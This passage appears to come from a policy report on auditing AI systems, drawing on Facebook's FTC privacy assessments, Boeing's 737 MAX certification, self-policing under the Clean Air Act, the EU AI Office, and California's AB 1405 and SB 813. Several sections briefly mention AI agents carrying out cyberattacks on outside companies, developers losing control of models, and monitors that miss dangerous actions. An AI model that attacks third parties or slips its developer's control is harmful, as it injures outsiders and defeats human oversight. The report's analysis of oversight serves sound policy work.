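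Only 44 systems fail the weak audit, and 30 of them are unsafe. If the regulator inspects only those 44, it finds 30 unsafe systems, half as many as it would find with no audits. If it also uses its other 156 inspections on randomly chosen systems that passed, it finds about 44 more, for a total of 74. A weak audit can therefore help a regulator that keeps inspecting systems that passed, but harm one that stops.

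Inspecting firms that passed also shows the regulator how good the audits are. In 50 random inspections of these firms, it would expect to find about 14 unsafe systems after a weak audit and about 4 after a strict one.

To check someone else's audit, a regulator needs enough staff with the technical skill to recognise a fault. It also helps to have the auditor's working papers, the notes and test records behind the conclusion. These show whether the auditor tested a safeguard or only read the policy describing it. Without them, the regulator has to repeat the work or trust the conclusion. Some rules remove that choice, as when bank capital rules automatically accepted a AAA rating.

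### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required Facebook to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. In a letter to a member of the public, the FTC (2012) called these assessments "privacy audits".

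*Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) describes how much people expected of these audits. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said auditors would make sure that Facebook and Google, which were under similar orders, kept the promises in their privacy policies. Observers thought the audits would make up for the FTC's lack of resources to monitor the companies itself.

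Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC under a contract that is not public. Facebook also chose the type of assessment, an "attestation", in which managers make claims about their company and an accountant gives an opinion on those claims. In its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC (2018) told Facebook's management that it had examined "Management's Assertion" about the privacy program, using criteria specific to the company. Facebook could and did change the standard from one assessment to the next, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*.

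Gray quotes a security expert who compares this kind of certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. Another expert says that an assessor, for example, checks that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set up access with a weak one. PwC's professional standards required only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, and MLex reports that a written policy was often enough.

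Gray, who had worked at the FTC, found other gaps in the public versions of the Facebook and Google assessments. They showed no sign that anyone had traced where users' data went, and an assessor who hadn't done so could hardly tell whether the data had gone somewhere it shouldn't have. The assessors also did not appear to ask whether users understood what they were agreeing to. Google's first assessment covered a period when the FTC was investigating a suspected violation of Google's order, but the public version did not mention the investigation. The FTC had blacked out much of the text before releasing it, so the hidden parts may have included some of what Gray found missing.

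PwC's 2017 report concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". By then Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested the personal data of 87 million Facebook users, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained the report through a freedom of information request. Facebook had learned of the breach in late 2015, during the period PwC was assessing. MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook’s practices were A-OK* noted that nobody outside knew whether Facebook had told PwC. PwC either assessed the program without knowing about the breach or knew about it and still found the controls effective.

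The FTC could have examined the evidence behind the conclusion. Facebook had to keep the materials used to prepare each assessment and answer relevant FTC inquiries within ten days. Gray argues that the agency could have used these powers to carry out its own assessment. The FTC announced a new investigation only in March 2018, after the scandal became public.

It is less clear that the assessments made the FTC less vigilant. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued in a 2015 dissent that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. Her dissent is good evidence that an audit can persuade an official to leave a company alone, but the FTC brought the case anyway. The agency had so few staff that it might never have examined Facebook's dealings with outside developers, even without PwC's reports. Ireland's data protection commissioner had reviewed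 Facebook directly in 2011 and 2012 and required 45 specific changes, so a regulator could do this work if it had the staff and made it a priority.

PwC reached the opposite conclusion in its next report, which covered the period to February 2019. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC said it could not complete the assessment but would have found the controls ineffective if it had. Among other faults, Facebook had not properly authorised the developers who built products on its platform and lacked an adequate procedure for handling misuse of users' data.

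PwC delivered this report to Facebook in June 2019, while the FTC was investigating the company. Knowing that officials would read its work closely may have made PwC stricter, as back-checks did for auditors in Gujarat. But the scandal had exposed problems that even a lenient assessor could not ignore, and Facebook's case alone is not enough to separate the two explanations.

### What the 2019 settlement changed

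In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept stricter assessments. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) still lets Facebook select its assessor, but an FTC official can reject the choice. A committee of independent directors must also approve any decision to appoint or remove the assessor, and it meets with the assessor without management present.

The assessor must now give the FTC its documents within ten days of a request, and cannot withhold any as confidential, as trade secrets or as legally privileged. It must list the evidence behind each finding and explain why that evidence is sufficient, and it cannot rely primarily on what managers say. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor. If Facebook confirms that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must tell both the assessor and the FTC within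 30 days. That rule would have required Facebook to report Cambridge Analytica soon after confirming the breach.

The first assessor under the new terms, the consulting firm Protiviti, reported "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy program. Protti (2021), Facebook's privacy chief, wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the agreement had already improved nearly every aspect of the company's approach. He also noted that the assessor was required to identify any gaps, so finding some does not prove the assessment was rigorous. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the gaps were, because Facebook and the FTC removed the details from the version given to the press, according to MLex's *Facebook’s comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*.

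Two FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, and critics told The Hill that it created a "paper trail" without changing Facebook's business model. A paper trail is still useful if the regulator reads it. The new terms remove most of the obstacles to re-checking an assessment, but they do not require the FTC to do so.

### The Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

PwC was a separate company, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies that new aircraft are safe, lets some of a manufacturer's own employees do part of that work on its behalf. Boeing calls these employees authorized representatives. The House Transportation Committee (2020) said they had an inherent conflict of interest because they worked for the company whose aircraft they were certifying.

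Delegation is useful because a modern airliner is too complex for the FAA to check every part, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. The FAA had relied on delegation for decades while flying became much safer.

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

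The FAA gave MCAS less scrutiny than it needed, partly because of how Boeing described it. According to the committee, Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down the idea that it was new. Good Morning America quotes the committee's conclusion that Boeing did this to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. A regulator with limited staff has to concentrate on the riskiest parts of a design, so a company can steer inspectors away from a part by labeling it routine.

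The authorized representatives, who did the FAA's work, should have corrected this. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing, including about what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee counted Boeing's failure to address these concerns among the core causes of the disaster.

But better information might not have been enough. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Even a regulator with skilled staff who re-check a company's work can fail if its managers side with the company.

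Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the final report, so it was not a neutral technical inquiry. The FAA replied that its certification processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The agency's head had earlier told Congress that the system was not broken. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, thought the system was plainly inadequate because it had found the 737 MAX compliant when the plane was not safe.

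Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can operate the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the individual employees who do delegated work and assigns its own advisers to them. The law bans managers from interfering with these employees. The FAA must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain findings about critical features.

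These changes make the FAA more likely to hear about the next fault like the one in MCAS. But Boeing still pays the representatives, and a law cannot easily stop FAA managers from deferring to a manufacturer. The crashes also do not show that flying would have been safer without delegation. The FAA would have needed many more engineers to do the work itself, and without them it might have checked the aircraft less thoroughly or taken years longer to approve it.

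### Self-policing while inspectors keep visiting

Air pollution control in the United States is a more encouraging example. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to look for their own violations and report them to the regulator. The researchers asked when such promises led to better compliance and when they were only for show.

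Plants were more likely to keep their promise when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

Penalties may still be useful despite the finding about threats. A plant already facing punishment may promise anything to escape it, and inspectors would have little influence if they could never punish anyone. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's article about the study, another scholar points to plenty of data suggesting that "big sticks" improve compliance.

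In their companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that plants that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events, such as accidents, that released toxic pollution. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of these plants. The researchers found strong evidence of both effects among plants with clean records and none among plants with problematic ones.

This suggests that regulators used the promises sensibly. They combined each promise with what they knew from years of inspections, and reduced their scrutiny only where the promise was likely to be sincere. They could then spend more time on the worst plants, as the regulator in the earlier example did with systems that failed the strict audit.

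The two studies are in tension, however. If plants keep their promises because regulators are watching, rewarding them with less scrutiny may weaken their reason to do so. Some reduction in scrutiny was evidently safe for plants with good records, but a regulator that stopped visiting altogether could not count on the same results.

The studies have other limits. Plants chose whether to make the promise, so careful managers may account for some of the improvement. The plants also checked themselves, whereas PwC was an outside firm. But the Gujarat experiment, whose new system included back-checks, supports the same conclusion for outside auditors. Regulators also have to re-check competently, which New York City's department failed to do with hiring audits.

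AI regulators lack the long records that air inspectors have, so they cannot easily tell which developers have earned lighter scrutiny. An early decision to rely on outside audits would therefore be closer to a guess.

### What the EU AI Office can re-check

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal position of the three main government bodies that test AI. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, request access to the models, run its own evaluations and require changes. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

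The EU AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people. The office as a whole employs around 125, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. If the unit did nothing else and split into six teams of six, the size of Apollo's team at OpenAI, and each team spent four months on one kind of risk, it could carry out 18 such assessments a year. That is enough to re-check a sample of outside assessments, but far too few to examine every important risk at every company. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the EU's AI law, wants more staff and guarantees of the office's independence.

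In late August the office sent its first formal requests for information, some of which covered independent external evaluations of models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the office can test the model itself. A Commission spokesman said the rules had already forced developers to hand over information, but would not give details.

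The right to test a model does not guarantee access to it. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US government issued export control orders, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The official also admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because it depends on their technology. Like the FAA, the AI Office could therefore have capable staff whose superiors are reluctant to act on what they find.

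The law may also leave a gap early in a model's life. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, say the rules do not cover research, testing or development. The Commission says it can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. This power would cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently the Commission could use it only after something had gone wrong.

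Repeating a developer's tests would not reveal whether they were the right tests. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers still partly define for themselves what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. PwC had the same problem when it judged Facebook by Facebook's own criteria. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, so that regulators can see and compare them without dictating them. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which could give officials access similar to METR's at Anthropic.

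### What the British and American testers can re-check

Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute could use the skills they showed in testing GPT-5.5 to repeat an outside evaluator's tests and identify those that were too easy. But no British law requires developers to give the institute their models or auditors to give it their working papers, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

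The American body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently CAISI), also depends on cooperation. By May it had voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. It receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if nothing follows from the result.

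The centre can still do some useful checks. In October Scale AI published the results of DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the centre. The questions cover knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses, and developers have not seen them, so cannot train their models to pass. Scale tested about 30 models, which usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. If an auditor had certified that a model refused such requests, government testers could use DualChem to check.

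Questions and answers help less with AI agents, which carry out long tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake it made along the way. To re-check an audit of an agent, a regulator would need the full record of the agent's steps. For work inside a company, only the developer and perhaps its auditor would have that record, and CAISSI has no power to demand it from either.

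The centre's independence is also in doubt. It has no permanent director, and two former officials told Associated Press that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* repeats a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

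Outsiders will struggle to tell who is right, because the centre has stopped publishing its research. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. American officials publish the results of their car crash tests, so buyers can compare them with the manufacturer's claims. If CAISSI re-checked an AI audit and found it wrong, customers would keep trusting the original pass unless somebody told them.

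## Effects on lawsuits and on support for stronger law

An audit may become evidence years later, when someone who has been hurt sues the developer. If judges and jurors treat a pass from a lenient audit as proof of care, developers have less reason to prevent future accidents. But an audit record can also help the victim, because it may show that the developer knew about a fault and did nothing.

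### California's two laws on AI auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors in general, and SB 813, which creates a higher tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to Mondaq, California was the third state to recognise AI auditors in this way, after Connecticut and Virginia.

Neither law creates a general duty to be audited. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or run an AI system in the state. Other laws may require audits of particular products. For example, SB 1119, which Newsom signed the next day, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots.

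AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to sell a "covered AI audit", which examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work or taking a job where a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor cannot assign someone who was responsible for the matter being audited at the client within the past year. A reasonable fee from the client does not count as a conflict.

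An IVO must also show expertise in assessing AI risks, and the state's Government Operations Agency can suspend or end its designation. The company under assessment can pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rule stops a company from offering a bonus for a pass, but it can still hire a more lenient IVO next time, just as factories in Gujarat could change auditors.

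Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and any changes in its funding, but it need not report what it found at particular companies. Under AB 1405, the audit report goes to the client. A customer may therefore learn only that an approved auditor had audited the company.

On September 18, Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

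| Step | Deadline in the laws | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria and procedures for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Open the auditor registry | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Stop unregistered auditors from selling covered audits | January 1, 2029 | No change |

The order gives December as the date for the registry, but summaries of it differ. Mondaq gives May 2027 in one place and December in another. Unregistered auditors will still be able to work for about 13 months after the December date.

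### From immunity to "relevant"

SB 813 began as a much stronger protection for developers. Under the March 2025 version, private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the reward for certification as civil immunity for harms the model caused. A legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a "rebuttable presumption", under which a court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Victims normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption's effect would have depended on how much more evidence judges demanded.

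Legislators removed the presumption. A later version of the bill would have had a state commission write a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law omits the commission and both standards. It provides only that, in a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an auditor audited to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

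Evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to prove or disprove something in dispute. SB 813 therefore helps a developer put its audit before a jury, but leaves the jury to decide how much weight to give it. American courts already treat compliance with industry standards much the same way, so the provision may change little. Mondaq calls the provision's exact meaning unclear, but tells developers that an audit may give them some protection.

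Lawyers will probably argue over which audits count. The law requires the agency to consider existing standards when it sets criteria for IVOs, and to consult working groups on identifying standards, but it doesn't require anyone to write a standard for auditing AI systems. The provision also doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO, and it refers only to whether an audit took place, not to the result. A developer whose auditor found serious faults could still claim credit for the audit, although the victim's lawyers could cite those faults against the developer.

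The provision is unlikely to matter in the first big case. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. SB 813 does not take effect until January 1, according to the office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, and the agency has until May to publish its criteria.

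### How much a pass should move a jury

In a civil case, the victim usually wins if the developer was more likely than not careless. Suppose the other evidence puts the chance of carelessness at 60 percent, and the jury then learns that the developer passed an audit. Assume careful and careless developers pass at the same rates as the safe and unsafe systems in the earlier example.

If the audit was the weak one, which 98 percent of careful developers and 90 percent of careless ones pass, the chance that the developer was careless falls only to 58 percent, and the victim should still win. If it was the strict one, which only 20 percent of careless developers pass, the chance falls to 23 percent, and the developer should win. A jury that mistakes the weak audit for the strict one will reject a claim it should have accepted.

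Jurors have to make the same judgment, though they don't calculate in this way. They may find it hard, because surveys on financial audits found that judges and jurors disagree widely with auditors about what auditors do. Jurors could also misunderstand a covered audit in California, because it examines controls that a company needs for legal compliance. The state's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. A developer could pass an audit of whether it followed a modest framework, and the jury might conclude that the model was safe.

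Politicians have encouraged that reading. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says that Californians deserve to know that AI systems are safe and secure, and that industry cannot "grade its own homework". But under her law, companies can still assess their own systems unless another law requires an audit.

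### What judges did with employers' policies

American discrimination cases are one test of whether courts trust company procedures too much. Employers have long defended themselves by citing their anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal systems for evaluating staff.

In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Lauren Edelman, Linda Krieger and colleagues examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. (This is not the Edelman who studied website seals.) They distinguished judges who only mentioned an employer's compliance procedures from those who treated them as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge inferred that the employer had obeyed the law because it had a procedure, without asking whether the procedure worked. For example, a judge might accept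 a written grievance procedure as evidence of fair treatment even if managers ignored every complaint.

Deference became more common over the period. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs had little power, and when the legal claim required the judge to assess the organisation itself. A victim who sues an AI developer for carelessness would also be asking the court to assess an organisation, probably one much richer than the victim.

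In *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, two 1998 cases about sexual harassment by supervisors, the Supreme Court made such procedures part of a formal defence. An employer could escape liability if it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use its procedures. The defence was not available if the supervisor had also fired or demoted the victim. Judges can still ask whether an employer's procedures worked, but an employer that has none will struggle to use the defence.

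The study supports the fear that audits could become a legal shield, but it has limits. It covers only written opinions, and most disputes end before a judge writes one. More employers had formal procedures by 1999 than in 1965, so judges had more chances to defer to them. Lauren Edelman and colleagues also could not independently establish which employers had discriminated, so a judge who deferred without looking closely may sometimes have reached the right result.

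SB 813 makes an audit legally relevant, which in the study was the step before deference. Its words "not conclusive" should stop a judge from dismissing a case because of an audit alone, but a judge could still give the audit a lot of weight without asking what the auditor tested. A judge might be tempted to do this in a case about AI training, where the alternative is to hear long, conflicting expert testimony about monitoring systems.

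### How audit records could help victims

AB 1405 also requires auditors to create evidence that may later count against a developer. The audit report must give the results and the documents that support them, describe each fault and, where appropriate, how to fix it, and state whether the company followed its own safety rules. It must also list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must keep these records for at least ten years.

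Suppose an auditor reports that a developer's monitoring system misses a fifth of dangerous actions and explains how to fix it. The developer releases the model without the fix, and the model causes the kind of accident that monitoring should have stopped. The victim's lawyers would have a signed document showing what the managers knew, which they would otherwise have to piece together from emails and testimony. California also allows punitive damages, on top of compensation, against defendants who consciously disregard other people's safety.

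A victim has to obtain the audit report before using it as evidence. Since the law doesn't require publication, the victim's lawyers may not learn what the report contains until they have sued and demanded documents. A company might also have its own lawyers commission a review and then argue that the findings are confidential legal advice. Some New York employers paid for bias audits and withheld the results, possibly because they worried about being sued.

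A weak audit helps victims less than a strict one because the auditor checks less and so records less, yet the developer can still tell the jury that an audit took place. The section on limitations might partly offset this if the auditor completes it honestly. A victim's lawyer could read out that the auditor never tested the safeguard that failed, and the pass would then lose most of its power to persuade the jury.

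Lawyers who advise companies see legal risk in making promises. After the midterm elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A broken promise can give officials grounds to accuse a company of deception, as happened to Facebook over privacy. This risk may lead careful companies to keep their promises and others to promise less.

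The prospect of lawsuits could also pressure companies into getting voluntary audits. Mondaq tells investors to ask further questions if a company has no audit record. While SB 813 was before the legislature, BSA, which represents software companies, objected that the bill could create an expectation that companies need a state-designated IVO even where another form of accountability would suit them better. BSA's members would have to pay for these audits, but the concern is reasonable. If juries come to expect an audit, every developer will want one, especially those most likely to be sued. An easy audit would then attract the same kind of company that bought TRUSTe's seals.

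No court has yet decided how to treat an audit under SB 813. The discrimination cases make it plausible that judges will give lenient audits too much credit, but California's legislators rejected the stronger protection and required records that could be used against developers. A strict audit that the victim's lawyers can read could leave a careless developer worse off in court than having no audit. A lenient audit that records few faults is much more likely to protect the developer.

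### Whether small measures weaken support for larger ones

An audit that persuades nobody in court could still affect which laws pass. Voters may lose interest in a strict law if they think companies are dealing with the problem, and officials may welcome a reason to avoid a fight with a powerful industry.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials respond when companies adopt voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

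The finding about officials matters most for the politics of audits, because officials know more than voters and have more influence over what becomes law. The finding about whole industries also applies to AI, because the heads of six leading AI companies signed the White House accord, and the public could easily think the whole industry had joined.

Lower support for a law can be reasonable. If companies have already fixed most of a problem, a strict law may no longer be worth the burden it imposes. Weak audits do harm by reducing support only if people give up a law that would have achieved more, which is most likely when people overestimate what the audits achieve.

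*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) looked at that kind of overestimate. It compared a carbon tax, which can cut emissions a lot but costs people money, with a "nudge", a small change in how a choice is presented. The nudge was to give households green electricity by default. A government can easily adopt both policies, yet in six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, introducing the nudge reduced support for the tax.

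Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. They removed the effect by telling people how little the nudge would achieve and making the tax seem less costly. People still supported the nudge as much as before.

This could change the result of the earlier example about a strict law. In that example, weak audits cut the law's chances from 50 percent to 40, and the expected number of accidents prevented was 30 with or without the audits. If telling legislators how little the audits achieve restores the law's chances to 50 percent, the expected number rises to 35 (half of the 60 accidents the law would prevent, plus half of the 10 the audits would prevent without it).

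Disclosure worked much better here than in the experiments with jars of coins. People who learn that an adviser has a conflict of interest still don't know how far to adjust their estimate. Telling them that a policy will have only a small effect gives them a much clearer idea of what to believe. Nobody can yet say how many accidents a particular AI audit will prevent, so an honest auditor may have to give the vaguer kind of warning.

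Both studies dealt with the environment and measured what people said they supported. In a real campaign, opponents would point out a program's faults, and an accident might change people's minds. The experiments are good evidence that voluntary measures can reduce support for stronger ones, but they can't show how many laws have failed for this reason.

### Voluntary promises in Washington

The White House accord that AI executives signed in September 2026 favoured self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq. Several bipartisan proposals in Congress would have required independent audits, incident reports or ways to shut down dangerous systems. Tam notes in *United States* that none had become law by late November.

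This is consistent with promises taking the place of law, but the administration's preference for voluntary measures could explain both the accord and the lack of binding rules. A president who would have opposed regulation anyway has good reason to welcome an industry promise, because he can offer it to people who are worried. In that case, the accord might have had no effect on his decision on regulation.

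Voters did not seem reassured. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He also reports that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* had reported a poll in which 77 percent of Californians wanted the government to require safety tests.

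High support does not prove that voluntary promises had no effect. Support might have been higher without them, and many respondents may never have heard of the accord. The polls also differed in their questions and in the groups surveyed, so they can't show whether support rose or fell.

A small effect on legislators might matter more than a large one on the public. According to Wiblin, the Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the midterms. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat backed an audit law, it would need 11 more senators and as many as 40 more representatives to survive a veto. An accord that reassured a dozen wavering Republican senators could decide whether an override succeeded, even if it didn't change public opinion.

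Wiblin wants stronger AI laws but expects a veto to be hard to override. He warns that a bill with enough votes to override one might be too diluted to be useful. Congress could therefore try to replace a voluntary promise with a strong rule and produce another weak one.

### Tighter rules in California

In California, proposals for stronger rules have so far followed weak ones. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill that included a "kill switch", a way to shut down a dangerous model. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency. After AI agents attacked outside companies in 2026, his September order revived parts of the vetoed bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

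The order asked for recommendations by November 16 on four possible changes:

- placing IVOs inside the laboratories of large developers
- having independent bodies verify the safety documents that developers must already file
- requiring a kill switch, with an IVO checking regularly that it works
- widening the definition of the incidents developers must report to include more cases where they lose control of a model

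All four proposals build on laws that critics could call weak. SB 53 had created the safety documents and the duty to report incidents, and SB 813 had provided for IVOs, although none yet existed. Without these laws, the experts would have had to propose such measures first. The proposals' direct use of the earlier laws is better evidence that weak rules can lead to strong ones than the order of events alone.

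California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on AI safety on November 18, ten weeks after signing a law stating that nobody had to be audited. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

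The panel wants the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies, according to CalMatters. Rif Saurous of METR gave one reason for this at a California Senate hearing in October, saying that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

Weak promises can reassure some politicians, but they can also give others something to attack. Washington's voluntary approach may have helped the case for tougher rules in this way. Newsom said that Trump was "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies. CalMatters notes that many people expect Newsom to run for president, so he benefits from the contrast with Trump.

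The recommendations are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators could weaken or reject the proposals, as they did with several parts of SB 813. Some other states are also going beyond voluntary promises, including Illinois, where annual compliance audits begin in 2028.

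### Why the 2026 record cannot settle the question

Nobody can observe what would have happened in the United States in 2026 without the companies' promises. The attacks by AI agents, the promises and an election campaign all came within a few months of one another, so their effects are hard to separate. Comparing states doesn't solve the problem, because legislators in every state heard about the same national accord.

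Suppose the attacks alone would have raised the chance of a mandatory audit law in California from 20 percent to 80 percent, but the promises reduced it by 15 points, to 65 percent. The promises would have prevented part of the increase, but an observer who saw the state moving towards stricter rules might conclude that they had done no harm. The chance could also have risen to 65 percent if the attacks had raised it only to 50 percent and anger at the accord had added another 15 points.

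Companies also tend to make promises when they expect regulation, so promises and new laws would often appear together even if every promise delayed a law. Where governments do not intend to regulate, companies may make promises just to please them, and the lack of a law would then be weak evidence of what the promises did.

Past cases have a similar problem. Stricter rules followed weak privacy assessments at Facebook and lightly supervised certification at Boeing, but only after a scandal at Facebook and two crashes of Boeing planes. The weak systems didn't prevent reform forever, but neither case shows whether reform would have come earlier if officials had not been able to point to a system already in place.

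If weak audits delay a stricter law even briefly, the delay can allow more accidents than the audits prevent. Suppose a strict law would pass in three years and then prevent 6 accidents a year, or 42 over the next ten years. Weak audits could start now and prevent 1 accident a year until the law replaces them. If they cause no delay, the total prevented rises to 45. Each year of delay reduces that total by 5, so the audits do net harm if they delay the law by more than about seven months. If they bring the law forward by a year, because legislators can copy methods that auditors have already tested, the total rises to 50.

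Researchers could run a better test by telling a random half of voters or legislative staff about a voluntary audit program, then asking both halves how strongly they support a mandatory one. They could also tell some of the informed half what the auditors were unable to check. This would show whether the findings on environmental programs carry over to AI, but not whether a legislature would have acted sooner without the voluntary program.

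### When a weak national rule overrides state law

A weak federal rule can also block stronger state rules directly, because Congress can bar states from making their own rules on the same subject. If Congress required only an easy audit and barred states from demanding more, California could not enforce its stricter version, even if every voter knew how weak the federal one was.

In October 2025, safety advocates debated whether to accept a bargain of this kind. Dean Ball and Anton Leicht proposed federal rules for the most advanced AI in exchange for overriding state AI laws more broadly. They wanted a deal soon because Leicht expected worries about children and jobs to crowd out concern about advanced AI and weaken safety advocates' position.

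Shakeel Hashim replied in Transformer that such a deal could not pass and would mean abandoning allies that safety advocates needed. He preferred a narrower exchange, in which Congress would override state law only on the safety of advanced AI and adopt transparency rules and perhaps a testing regime. He agreed with Leicht that other worries would probably crowd out concern about advanced AI, but thought safety advocates could bargain without conceding much because voters wanted regulation.

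The attacks of 2026 show a risk in Hashim's narrower exchange. If Congress had adopted a modest testing rule in late 2025 and barred states from going further on advanced AI, California might have been unable to require independent audits in response to the attacks, depending on the exact wording of the federal law.

Newsom has asked Congress either to adopt California's framework or to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling" (Newsroom America). A federal minimum would protect people in states without their own rules and let other states demand more. Companies can reasonably object that they might have to satisfy several different audit laws. One national standard would save them that expense, but only Congress could tighten it if it proved too weak.

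## Changes that make audits harder to pass without being safe

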